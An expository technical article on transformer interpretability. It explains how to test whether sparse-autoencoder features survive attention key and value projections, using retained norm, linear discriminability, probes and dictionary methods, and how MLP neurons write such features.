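# Whether Features Survive the Key and Value Projections of Attention, and Which Feed-Forward Neurons Write Them

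## What is a feature, and how do attention heads and feed-forward neurons act on it?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a vector of numbers for each token, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers before it predicts the next token. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between the tokens' vectors, and a feed-forward part, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each vector separately. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that uses a model's weights and activations to try to work out what these parts compute.

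A feature is a direction in a token's vector whose strength varies with some recognisable property of the input, such as whether the text is in French or a quotation is still open. Once researchers have found a feature, they can ask about its survival, meaning whether they can still detect it after an attention head has compressed the vector into much smaller keys and values. They can also ask which of the MLP's thousands of hidden units put the feature into the vector, which is the question of attribution.

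### The residual stream

The vector that the model keeps for each token is the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the model looks up in a table, and every attention and MLP layer adds its output to it. If x is the stream at the start of a layer, then

x_mid = x + (sum of the outputs of the layer's attention heads)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

At any depth, the residual stream equals the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have written at that token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. What one layer adds stays there unless another layer deletes it. The paper reports hints that deletion happens. Some MLP neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, so they may remove what activates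 them.

Far more neurons write to the residual stream than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues report that the stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention head often works in 64 or 128. One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons as there are dimensions have already written to the stream.

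The stream is a sum of the layers' outputs, and people often call this structure linear. An undated note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, correctly objects to the word, because each output depends non-linearly on what came before. If a researcher adds a vector at layer 10, the outputs of layer 11 and all later layers change too, in ways that can't be predicted from the sum. The sum describes one pass through the model exactly, but to learn what would have happened without one of the terms, a researcher has to run the model again.

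### Features as directions, and superposition

Features are treated as directions in the residual stream, rather than as individual coordinates, because the choice of coordinates is arbitrary. Rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, gives a model with identical behaviour. The hidden units of an MLP are not arbitrary in this way because the layer applies a non-linear function to each one separately, which makes the neuron a sensible unit for attribution.

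If all features were at right angles to one another, a stream with 4,000 dimensions could hold at most 4,000 of them, and a dot product with each feature's direction would read that feature without interference from the others. In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this in very small networks. Each network compressed a list of feature values f into a shorter vector h = W f and was trained to recover f as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. With five features, two dimensions and features that were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important features. When the features were sparse, meaning rarely active, it also stored others at overlapping angles, which a purely linear version never did.

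A small calculation shows why sparsity matters. Suppose five features are unit vectors in a plane, 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, the dot product with its own direction is 1, and the dot product with either neighbour's direction is 0.31. A small negative bias followed by a ReLU removes that false signal. But if two features 144 degrees apart are active together, the dot product is 0.62 for the absent feature between them and only 0.19 for each active feature. The scheme works as long as such coincidences are rare. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their toy results carry over to real networks, though overlapping directions are now a standard working assumption.

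### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Superposition would also explain why single neurons are often hard to interpret. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a one-layer language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. To get at cleaner units, they trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. An SAE consists of two equations:

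z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec = b_dec + Σ_i z_i d_i

The encoder turns the vector x into a long list z of feature activations, most of them zero, using a non-linear function σ such as ReLU. The decoder computes an approximation x̂ by adding up the directions d_i, each multiplied by its activation z_i. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activation, ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i |z_i|. The penalty pushes most activations to zero. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 MLP neurons. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), dictionaries for SAEs on the residual stream of larger models usually have 16 to 128 times as many features as the stream has dimensions. The reconstruction is never perfect, so x = x̂ + ε, where the error ε may contain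 things the dictionary has missed.

Each feature in an SAE has an encoder direction e_i (row i of W_enc) and a decoder direction d_i (column i of W_dec). The SAE measures the feature by taking the dot product of e_i with the stream, adding a bias and applying σ. When the feature is active, the SAE adds back d_i. If features overlap, it helps for the two directions to differ. Suppose two features write along d_1 = (1, 0) and d_2 = (0.6, 0.8). Measuring the first feature along d_1 would also pick up 0.6 of the second. Measuring it along e_1 = (1, −0.75), which is about 37 degrees away from d_1, gives exactly 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second. With more features than dimensions, no encoder direction can cancel all the other features, so the bias and the non-linearity have to suppress what remains.

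The angle between the two directions varies in practice. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat a feature as the pair of directions and report that the two align closely in SAEs for Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, they compared encoder directions with the model's input-token vectors and decoder directions with its output-token vectors, and counted the features whose best-matching tokens formed a coherent cluster. On the encoder side, the share of such features was very high in the early layers and negligible after the first third of the model, while on the decoder side it rose from near zero to over 50% at the last layer. Part of this difference may come from the model, since Llama-3.1-8B has separate vectors for input and output tokens, whereas Gemma 2 has one shared set. The result is therefore weak evidence about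 the angle between e_i and d_i, but still a good reason not to treat them as interchangeable. The direction to follow when studying what a head receives from an active feature is d_i, while e_i is the one to compare with when studying what raised the SAE's measurement of that feature.

A transcoder is a close relative of the SAE. It has the same two equations, but its encoder takes the input of an MLP layer and its decoder has to predict that layer's output:

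z = σ(W_enc x_in + b_enc), with W_dec z + b_dec ≈ MLP(x_in)

An SAE describes a vector at one place in the model, whereas a transcoder approximates the MLP's computation. A transcoder feature's encoder direction applies to the MLP's input and its decoder direction to the MLP's output, so there is no reason to expect the two directions to point the same way.

### One attention head, written out

Before a head reads the stream, the model normalises it. Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation r, and then applies a learned scale γ and shift β to each entry:

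n = γ ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / r + β

(⊙ means multiplication entry by entry.) Many newer models use RMSNorm, which leaves out the mean and the shift and divides by the root mean square instead. From the normalised stream n_s at each token s, the head computes a query, a key and a value:

q_s = W_Q n_s,  k_s = W_K n_s,  v_s = W_V n_s

Each matrix maps the full stream down to the head's own small dimension, d_head. To decide how much token t should attend to an earlier token s (or to itself), the head takes the dot product of t's query with s's key, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

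S_ts = q_t · k_s / √d_head

A_ts = exp(S_ts) / Σ_u exp(S_tu), with u running over t and all earlier tokens

The head then averages the values with these weights and maps the result back up to the size of the stream, where the model adds it at token t:

head_t = W_O Σ_s A_ts v_s

Substituting the definitions separates a head into two parts. The QK circuit, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, determines where the head attends. The score depends on the weights only through this product, since S_ts = n_tᵀ W_QK n_s / √d_head. The OV circuit, W_OV = W_O W_V, determines what the head writes once it attends somewhere. The output depends only on this product, since head_t = Σ_s A_ts W_OV n_s. Elhage and colleagues, who introduced this way of writing a head, illustrate the separation with a thought experiment in which the model is run once to record the attention weights, then again with those weights frozen. On the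 second run, the head's output is a linear function of the normalised stream.

Most current models also encode position by rotating the queries and keys, a method called rotary embedding. A rotation is a linear map, so it inserts a matrix that depends on the distance between two tokens into the middle of W_QK and leaves the rest of the algebra unchanged.

### The MLP and its neurons

A plain MLP layer normalises the stream, multiplies it by an input matrix, applies a non-linear function σ to each entry, and multiplies the result by an output matrix. Leaving out biases:

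a = σ(W_in n)

MLP(x) = W_out a = Σ_j a_j w_j

Neuron j is one hidden unit of this layer. Its input weights are row j of W_in, its activation is the number a_j, and its output weights are w_j, column j of W_out. The neuron can only add a multiple of w_j to the stream, whatever the input. Zhang and colleagues follow an older usage in which a neuron's input weights are its "key" and its output weights are its "value". These are not the keys and values of attention.

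Many modern models use a gated MLP, which has three matrices:

a = SiLU(W_gate n) ⊙ (W_up n)

MLP(x) = W_down a = Σ_j a_j w_j

SiLU(y) is y multiplied by a sigmoid of y, so it is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to y for large positive ones. A neuron now has two sets of input weights, a row of W_gate and a row of W_up, and its output weights are a column of W_down. The gate mostly controls whether the neuron is on, and the up projection supplies a size and a sign. If the gate input is 2 and the up input is −1.5, the activation is about −2.6, and the neuron subtracts its output weights from the stream. If the gate input is −4 instead, the activation is only about 0.1. A gated neuron can therefore strengthen a feature on one token and weaken it on the next, which a plain ReLU neuron cannot do.

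### What these equations make possible

Keys and values are linear functions of the normalised stream, and this is what allows one to push a feature through them. Elhage and colleagues point out that everything in LayerNorm except the division by r is a fixed operation that one can merge into the neighbouring weights. After that merger, and with the SAE's description of the stream put in place of x, the key at a token becomes

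k = (1/r) (Σ_i z_i W_K d_i + W_K b_dec + W_K ε) + constant

Each feature contributes its own vector, W_K d_i, and the key is the sum of these vectors plus the contributions of the bias and the SAE's error. The same holds for values, with W_V in place of W_K. If a model normalises its keys again after the projection, this sum gives the key before that second normalisation.

The factor r depends on everything in the stream, so removing one feature slightly rescales all the others. Liu and Deng normalise each decoder direction on its own, which they acknowledge is an approximation. Across 128 heads in Gemma-2-9B, scores with and without this step put features in much the same order, with a mean rank correlation of at least 0.90. This supports using the scores to rank features, but gives less support to claims about the size of an effect on a particular token.

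Because feature directions overlap in superposition, W_K d_i will rarely be exactly zero, even for a feature that plays no part in what the head does, so a non-zero W_K d_i is a poor test of survival. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider such unwanted connections a central issue in moving from explaining one example to explaining a whole model.

The MLP's output is a sum over neurons, so its dot product with any direction splits exactly into one term per neuron, called that neuron's write contribution. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* notes that in architectures that apply another normalisation after the MLP, the output is no longer linear in the activations. We can still divide it up for a given token by holding the normalisation factor at its actual value, but the resulting shares apply only to that token and do not show what would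 happen if a neuron were silent. The embedding and the attention heads also write to the residual stream and can also contribute to a feature, so a full account has to include them.

Whether a feature survives projection depends on the head. A head that cannot read a feature leaves it unchanged in the residual stream, because the head computes its keys and values from a copy of the stream and adds its output to the original. The feature remains available to the other heads in the layer, the MLP that follows, and every later layer until a component writes its negative to the stream.

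## What can a key or value projection remove from a feature?

A head's key matrix W_K has one row for each dimension of the key and one column for each dimension of the stream. In GPT-2 small, W_K has 64 rows and 768 columns, so the key is a list of 64 numbers, each the dot product of one row with the normalised stream vector.

The rows span a subspace of the stream called the row space, whose dimension is the rank of the matrix and cannot exceed 64. The directions orthogonal to every row make up the null space, which here has at least 704 dimensions. If a feature's direction d lies in the null space, then W_K d = 0, and the feature affects that head's keys only through its small effect on the normalisation factor r, however active it is. The same is true of W_V and the head's values. The two matrices generally have different row spaces, so a feature can be missing from a head's keys but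 present in its values, or the reverse.

A feature's direction belongs to the stream before normalisation, so the matrix to analyse is W_K with the fixed parts of LayerNorm merged into it:

W = W_K diag(γ) C, with C = I − 11ᵀ/d_model

d_model is the number of stream dimensions, diag(γ) applies the learned scale, and C subtracts the mean (1 is a vector of ones). Leaving out γ gives the wrong row space. Subtracting the mean also removes one dimension, as Murphy (2026) notes in *Tracing distinguishability through transformer processing with stochastic LayerNorm*, so no head can detect a feature that raises all 768 entries by the same amount. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so it doesn't remove this dimension. From here on, W is the merged matrix for either keys or values.

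### Retained norm and its chance level

The retained norm of a direction is the share of its length that lies in the row space:

retained norm = ‖P d‖ / ‖d‖

The matrix P, which projects onto the row space of W, comes from the singular value decomposition of W. This decomposition describes W as a list of perpendicular unit directions v_1, v_2 and so on in the stream, each with a gain σ_i (its singular value) and a matching direction in the key. Then ‖P d‖² = Σ_i (v_i · d)², where the sum is over the directions with nonzero gain.

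The raw length of W d is a poor measure of how much of d gets through, because it also depends on how much the matrix scales the part that does: ‖W d‖² = Σ_i σ_i² (v_i · d)². Suppose v_1 has a gain of 10, v_2 has a gain of 0.1, and v_3 lies in the null space. Then v_2 gets through completely, and its image has length 0.1. The image of 0.1 v_1 + 0.995 v_3 has length 1, ten times as long, even though the matrix removes the v_3 component, which is nearly all of that direction.

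The gains are also partly arbitrary. If we multiply W_V by any invertible matrix M and W_O by M⁻¹, the head's output does not change, because it depends only on the product W_O W_V. The raw length of W_V d can change greatly, while the row space and the retained norm stay the same. We can transform the keys in the same way, with a compensating change to the query matrix, though rotary embedding restricts the choice of M.

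Directions with low gains can still affect a model's output, so they are not equivalent to directions in the null space. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) computed the singular values of the query-key product for every head in three small models. On average, the strongest directions, numbering 27–33% of the head dimension, accounted for 90% of the sum of squared singular values. They then reduced the key and value projections of two models with 64-dimensional heads to rank 32, which kept over 95% of that sum, but at most 15% of the generated tokens still matched those of the intact model. Some of the weak directions clearly mattered, but the experiment does not identify which ones because the cut affected many heads at once.

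To judge whether a retained norm is high, we need to know what chance would give. A random direction keeps on average d_head / d_model of its squared length, a standard result that appears in *Lecture Notes on Randomized Linear Algebra* (2016) and as an exercise in *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023). For one head of GPT-2 small this is 64/768, or 1/12, so a typical retained norm is about 0.29, the square root of 1/12. About 95% of random directions fall between 0.24 and 0.33. (Murphy's random 64-dimensional projections kept a similar share, around 0.1, of an information-theoretic measure of the difference between two stream states.)

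The same exercise gives a bound on how often a random direction does much better. The probability that its squared length is at least β times the average is at most

exp((d_head/2)(1 − β + log β))

A retained norm of 0.5 corresponds to a quarter of the squared length, so β = 3 and the bound is about 3 in 10 trillion. We should not expect to see this by chance, even when testing 100,000 random directions against all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. But real features are not random directions. Both the features and the rows of W may align more with the directions in which the stream varies most, which alone could raise the retained norm of many unrelated features. It is therefore fairer to compare a feature's retained norm with those of other features in the same dictionary.

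### One head and a whole layer

The twelve heads of a GPT-2 small layer together have 12 × 64 = 768 key rows, as many as the residual stream has dimensions. *Keyless Attention* (2026), which proposes replacing keys with values, notes that a square value matrix is generically invertible under standard random initialisation, whereas one head's rectangular matrix cannot be. The same is true of key matrices, so no single GPT-2 head can preserve the whole stream, but the twelve together could preserve everything except the direction that LayerNorm removes.

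Training can reduce this coverage. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked how much the heads' row spaces overlap within each layer across published training checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model. It calculated overlap as the sum of the heads' separate ranks minus the rank of their stacked matrices. At the first checkpoint, after 100 training steps, the heads in a layer shared fewer than five dimensions. The overlap between keys then grew steeply, while the overlap between values stayed nearly flat. Each shared dimension lowers the joint rank by at least one, so a layer's keys can have a null space even when they have as many rows as the residual stream has dimensions. The overlap also makes a feature missing from one head's keys more likely to be missing from the keys of the layer's other heads than if the heads were independent.

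In many newer models the loss is certain, because the key projection has fewer rows than the stream has dimensions. In grouped-query attention, which *GQA* (2023) introduced, a group of query heads shares one key head and one value head. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 4,096 stream dimensions, 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads for the 8B model. A Hugging Face configuration file for a quantised copy of Llama-3.1-8B matches these figures and gives a head dimension of 128. Each layer's key projection therefore has 8 × 128 = 1,024 rows and removes at least 3,072 dimensions of the stream, as does its value projection. The two null spaces need not coincide, so only 2,048 dimensions are guaranteed to be lost from both.

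The table compares these models with three from Qasim and colleagues' tests. The percentages and the last column follow from the configurations by arithmetic.

| Model | Stream dimensions | Rows per key head | Average squared length a random direction keeps in one head | Key rows per layer | Minimum dimensions invisible to the layer's keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 64 | 8.3% | 768 | 0 (1 with LayerNorm) |
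| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 128 | 3.1% | 1,024 | 3,072 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2,560 | 256 | 10% | 1,024 | 1,536 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 128 | 8.3% | 256 | 1,280 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1,024 | 128 | 12.5% | 1,024 | 0 |

Qwen3-0.6B has eight key heads, like Llama 3.1 8B, but its stream is so much narrower that its keys could still depend on every dimension of it. By contrast, each layer of DeepSeek-V3 computes its keys and values from a shared 512-dimensional vector. *LIMINAL* (2025) lists 7,168 stream dimensions for the model, and 64 more key dimensions for position. Even if those 64 carry separate information, at least 6,592 dimensions of the stream affect neither the keys nor the values in that layer.

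### Why retained norm does not measure readability

A projection can preserve much of a feature's length and still make it impossible to distinguish from another feature. Take a stream with four dimensions and a key projection that keeps the first two coordinates. The feature f = (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) keeps 60% of its length and becomes (0.6, 0). A second feature, g = (1, 0, 0, 0), becomes (1, 0), which lies on the same line. A key of (0.6, 0) could therefore come from f at strength 1 or from g at strength 0.6. In the stream, the third coordinate distinguishes the two cases, because only f changes it. The ambiguity can remain even when a feature keeps nearly all of its length. For example, f′ = (0.96, 0, 0.28, 0) keeps 96% of its length and still projects onto the same line as g.

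A feature can also lose most of its length in the projection and still be readable from the key. For example, h = (0, 0.1, 0.995, 0) keeps only 10% of its length, but if nothing else varies along the second coordinate, the second entry of the key measures h exactly.

Readability therefore depends on the background, meaning everything else that varies in the same vector. Suppose that an active feature shifts the stream by d, and that the background has covariance matrix S (unrelated to the attention score S_ts). A linear readout takes the dot product of the stream with some vector u. The feature moves the result by u · d, and the background gives it a variance of uᵀSu. The best u is proportional to S⁻¹d, and with this choice the squared shift divided by the variance is

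before projection: dᵀ S⁻¹ d

This number is the feature's linear discriminability, and its square root is the shift in standard deviations of the background. The projection turns the shift into W d and the covariance into W S Wᵀ, so the discriminability becomes

after projection: (W d)ᵀ (W S Wᵀ)⁻¹ (W d)

(If W S Wᵀ is not invertible, a pseudo-inverse replaces the inverse.) The second number can never exceed the first, which is a textbook result. Reading the key with a vector u gives uᵀ(W x) = (Wᵀu)ᵀ x, so every linear readout of the key is also a linear readout of the stream, which has others as well. The best readout of the key therefore cannot beat the best readout of the stream.

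The two numbers are equal when S⁻¹d lies in the row space. The projection therefore has to preserve S⁻¹d, the best direction for measuring the feature. This usually differs from d, the direction the feature writes, much as an SAE's encoder direction differs from its decoder direction. Retained norm is a fair measure of readability only when the background is equally strong in every direction. In that case S⁻¹d points along d, and the projection keeps a share of the discriminability equal to the retained norm squared.

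Suppose g in the example has variance 1, and every coordinate also has independent noise of variance 0.01. The covariance matrix S is then diagonal, with entries 1.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01.

| Feature | Retained norm | Discriminability before | Discriminability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) | 0.60 | 64.4 | 0.36 |
| f′ = (0.96, 0, 0.28, 0) | 0.96 | 8.8 | 0.91 |
| h = (0, 0.1, 0.995, 0) | 0.10 | 100 | 1.00 |

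The feature with the lowest retained norm is the easiest to read from the key. If the background is Gaussian and each feature is present half the time, the best threshold on the key detects f correctly 62% of the time and h 69% of the time. Before the projection, both figures were above 99.9%.

In a real model, S has to be estimated from data, which takes many tokens to do reliably when the stream has thousands of dimensions. The formula also counts all background variance as interference. When features are sparse, much of that interference is only occasional, and a non-linear readout may recover the feature better than the formula suggests. The data-processing inequality, which Murphy uses to measure lost distinctions, is more general and covers non-linear readouts too. It implies that a projection can discard differences between two stream states but cannot create them. The more common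 way to estimate how much of a feature remains is to train a probe, which learns a readout from labelled examples.

### Rotary embedding and the key-value cache

Rotary embedding acts after the key projection. Qasim and colleagues write the key at position p as R_p W_K n_p, where R_p splits the key into pairs of entries and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to p. The angle grows by roughly a radian per token for the fastest pair and very slowly for others. The rotation is exactly invertible (R_pᵀ R_p = I), so it removes nothing. It doesn't change the null space, the retained norm, or the discriminability at any given position. The model does not rotate its values.

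Rotation makes the same feature point in different directions in keys at different positions, so a single linear readout fitted to rotated keys from many positions can miss a feature that is present in all of them. Researchers can avoid this by using the keys from before rotation or by undoing the rotation.

While generating text, a model usually stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. Qasim and colleagues tested whether this cache holds anything that the stream does not. In six models with between 135 million and 4 billion parameters, they recorded the stream entering each layer, recomputed the keys and values from it, and compared them with the cache. They matched exactly in every full-attention layer, where a token can attend to all earlier tokens. All six models also produced identical text when generating 30 tokens with and without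 the cache.

The exception was Gemma 3 4B, where the values still matched exactly but the keys did not. In 29 of its 34 layers, a token attends only to a sliding window of recent tokens. Qasim and colleagues explain that these layers rotate a key according to its position in the window, while their recomputation used its position in the whole text. Using the position in the window would correct the angle of rotation.

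These results confirm in running models that keys and values are fixed functions of the stream, as the equations imply, so the cache adds no information to it. They do not show that the stream can be recovered from the keys and values, which can contain much less information. Adding a vector from the key projection's null space to the normalised stream changes the stream but not the keys, so the keys alone do not determine the stream. In Gemma 3 4B, a layer's four key heads and four value heads produce 2,048 numbers per token from a stream of 2,560 dimensions, so at least 512 dimensions affect neither the keys nor the values.

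### Which stream dimensions weigh most in keys and values

Within the row space, some stream coordinates have much more weight than others. Each column of a key or value matrix corresponds to one stream coordinate, and the column's length shows how strongly the matrix amplifies that coordinate. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) flagged columns that were more than four standard deviations above the mean column length for the matrix, and called a coordinate persistent if its column was flagged in at least three layers.

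Dewage and colleagues found 52 persistent coordinates for keys and only 1 for values in LLaMA-2-7B. LLaMA-1-7B was similar, with 51 and 2, while BERT-base, an older and smaller model, had 7 and 0. In LLaMA-3-8B the counts rose to 98 for keys and 44 for values. They suggest that grouped-query attention may cause this rise, because fewer key-value heads have to specialise more. However, of the six models for which they list these counts, only LLaMA-3-8B uses grouped-query attention, and it also differs from LLaMA-2-7B in its training data and vocabulary, so the comparison cannot separate these possible causes.

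The counts are also weak evidence about whether any particular feature survives, because they concern single coordinates and a feature is usually a direction spread over many. A column's length is the raw length of one coordinate's image, so it shares the weakness of ‖W d‖. The measure also uses only the projection weights, so a coordinate with a long column may contribute little if the normalisation scale γ shrinks it first. The safest conclusion is that the key matrices of different layers tend to amplify some of the same coordinates, and that the value matrices in the older models hardly do this.

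Dewage and colleagues also removed parts of the matrices in LLaMA-3-8B and tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Setting the unusually large individual weights to zero lowered the score by 21.8 percentage points for keys and 4.8 for values, but they removed more than twice as many weights from the keys. Removing a random selection of 7,013 of the smaller singular values from the value matrices, about a fifth of the total, lowered the score from 66.0% to 25.4%. They did not repeat this with other random selections, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Still, discarding the weaker directions of a value matrix before computing retained norms risks losing directions the model depends on.

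## How does one test whether a feature can still be read from keys and values?

Retained norm depends only on a projection's weights, but a readable feature has to stand out from everything else in the key or value. Researchers have four kinds of test for this. The first needs only the model's weights and some comparison directions, the second and third need a large sample of tokens, and the fourth requires retraining the model. All four test what a head could read, but not whether the head uses it.

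### The weight test

The weight test computes the retained norm of a feature's decoder direction d_i under the merged matrix W of a head's key or value projection. This takes little computation, even for a whole dictionary. Projecting the encoder direction by mistake can change the result substantially, since *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports median angles of 24 to 50 degrees between encoder and decoder directions across several families of SAEs.

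The result means little without a baseline, and uniformly random directions are too weak a baseline if features and heads both favour the directions in which the stream varies most. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, showed how much the choice matters in a related experiment. They added vectors of equal length to the stream at layer 6 of GPT-2 small and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed over about 2 million tokens. SAE feature directions always had more effect than uniformly random ones. Features from some SAEs also had more effect than random directions with the same covariance as real activations, but features from others had less.

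To build a covariance-matched direction, Lee and Heimersheim drew two vectors from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations, and subtracted one from the other. Subtracting two real activations gave nearly the same results. Both kinds of direction can serve as controls in a weight test, and we can calculate roughly what to expect from them. If S is the covariance of the stream, the row space captures this share of their total squared length:

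tr(P S) / tr(S)

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Suppose one direction carries 40% of the variance in a 768-dimensional stream, the row space of a 64-dimensional head contains this direction, and the other 767 directions split the remaining variance equally. The share is then 0.40 + 0.60 × 63/767, or about 0.45, compared with 0.08 for uniformly random directions. A uniformly random direction would almost never reach a retained norm of 0.5, but that value would be slightly below the median for a covariance-matched direction.

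The other features in the same dictionary provide a further control. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), which examines the use of SAE features to suppress personal information, compared each selected feature with 20 other live features from the same SAE. Twenty is too few for a weight test, because an unremarkable feature has a 1 in 21 chance of scoring higher than all 20 controls in any given head, and would therefore do so in about seven of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. The test takes so little compute that it should use the whole dictionary.

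The test is most useful for deciding which heads to examine more closely, because a feature's retained norm, whether high or low, does not settle whether the feature can be read. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) applies the test in reverse, starting from a subspace of the residual stream that carries information the model uses. It projects each head's query or value weights onto that subspace and takes the length of the result as a measure of how strongly the head reads from it.

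### The probe test

The probe test trains the same kind of small classifier separately on the stream, a head's keys (before any rotary embedding) and that head's values, using the same tokens each time. A linear probe on the keys computes a score u · k + c and predicts that the feature is present when the score is positive. If the probe works on the stream but not on the keys, the key projection has probably removed the feature, or at least made it unreadable by a dot product.

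The simplest label is whether the SAE feature is active on the token. A probe on the stream will then nearly always succeed, because the SAE itself computes the activation from the stream with a dot product and a threshold. The probe's score is therefore only a ceiling for the scores on keys and values. An independent label, such as whether a quotation is open, avoids this circularity, but someone has to label the tokens.

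Researchers usually keep the probe linear, because a larger one can find more but is harder to interpret. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes between information that is present, that a linear probe can decode, and that only a more complex decoder can extract. It also warns that a powerful probe may learn the task itself. *MEMENTO* (2026) trains models to replace blocks of their reasoning with short summaries. It used a probe with hidden layers of 512 and 256 units to recover the five digits of a passcode from the keys and values of a summary. The summary's text had nothing to do with the passcode, yet the probe got 60–70% of the digits right. At a later summary, which could no longer attend to the relevant block, it still got 26.7% right in Qwen3-8B and 23.0% in Qwen3-32B, compared with 10% for the controls, which is chance. The digits were in the cache,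 but the probe received keys and values together, so we can't tell which held the digits or whether a dot product could have read them.

A probe's score needs several controls before it counts as evidence:

- **Held-out documents.** Tokens from the same document resemble one another, so the training and test tokens should come from different documents.
- **Shuffled labels.** A probe trained on randomly reordered labels should do no better than chance on the test documents. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) runs this control on several models, including Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and a second one that replaces the model's activations with random vectors.
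- **A measure that suits rare features.** If a feature is active on 1% of tokens, a probe that always predicts "absent" is 99% accurate. A better measure is the AUC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random token with the feature than to a random token without it. Chance is 0.5.
- **Equal dimensions.** In GPT-2 small, a probe on the stream has 768 numbers to work with and a probe on a key has 64. A further probe on a random 64-dimensional projection of the stream shows how much of the gap comes from size alone. If the keys do no better than this, the head has no special access to the feature.

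Correlated features are the hardest problem. Suppose a feature for French text lies in the null space of a head's key projection, while a feature for accented letters survives the projection. If each is active on half the tokens and they agree on 90% of them, a probe can predict the French feature from the keys with 90% accuracy by using the accent feature. One remedy is to test the probe on equal numbers of tokens with both features, neither, only the French feature and only the accent feature. On such a set, this probe's accuracy would fall to 50%.

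A real feature may have many correlates, and balancing them all is impractical, so a more general check uses the weights. When feature i is active at strength z_i, it directly adds z_i uᵀ W d_i / r to the probe's score, where r is the normalisation factor. We can average this contribution over the tokens where the feature is active, then divide by the difference in mean score between tokens with and without the feature. A ratio near 1 indicates that the feature itself accounts for the probe's signal, while a ratio near 0 indicates that the signal comes from the feature's correlates.

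A probe that passes all these checks shows that a dot product can recover the feature from the head's keys or values, but not that the model computes that dot product. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that nothing later reads. A negative result, in turn, may mean only that the readout was too weak to find the feature. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, tested whether a model's cache shows that a later record has replaced an earlier one. On synthetic pairs of records, learned readouts recovered distinctions that fixed similarity scores had missed.

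### The dictionary test

The dictionary test can check many properties at once, whereas the probe test checks one at a time. The researcher trains a new SAE on a head's keys and another on its values, then runs both and the stream's SAE on the same tokens. For each stream feature, the researcher finds the key or value feature whose activations correlate with it most strongly. The match should hold on new documents and be better than the best match for a shuffled copy of the stream feature's activations. Because two different features can occur together, it also helps to compare directions. If a key feature is the projection of stream feature i, its decoder direction should point roughly along W_K d_i.

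*Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads*, Farrell's undated account of a two-week project, is an early example of the first half of this test. Farrell trained SAEs on the queries and keys of heads whose roles were already known, in GPT-2 small and in a two-layer model with no MLPs. Some of these heads were induction heads, which continue repeated text by finding an earlier copy of the current token and attending to the token after it. The features found in their keys mostly had the form "I follow X", where X was a token or a group of related tokens.

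In the small model, Farrell used a text that mentions the Dursleys and ends in "Mr D", where the right continuation is "urs". The model gave this token a probability of 0.89, and 0.88 when it used keys and queries rebuilt from the SAEs. Removing the single key feature for "I follow D" reduced the probability to 0.008, while keeping only that feature gave 0.78, although a key had about 92 active features on average. A dictionary can therefore isolate the part of a key that matters for one prediction. The method worked less well in GPT-2 small, where reconstruction reduced one head's attention to the right token from 0.63 to 0.13. Farrell trained no SAEs on values and had yet to check whether the key features connect to what heads in earlier layers write.

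In later work, *Unlocking the Address Book*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on both keys and values. Each SAE reconstructs a 128-dimensional vector from the K most active features in a dictionary of 4,096. They measured the cosine similarity between the original vector and its reconstruction. At layer 30 of Yi-6B, an open language model, eight features gave a similarity of over 0.84 for keys but only 0.658 for values. Sixteen features raised the figure for values to 0.767. At layer 2, values reached 0.862 with eight features. (For keys at layer 16, the text gives about 0.81 and a figure caption gives more than 0.86.) Ma and colleagues conclude that keys are sparse, while values in deep layers are dense and need more active features.

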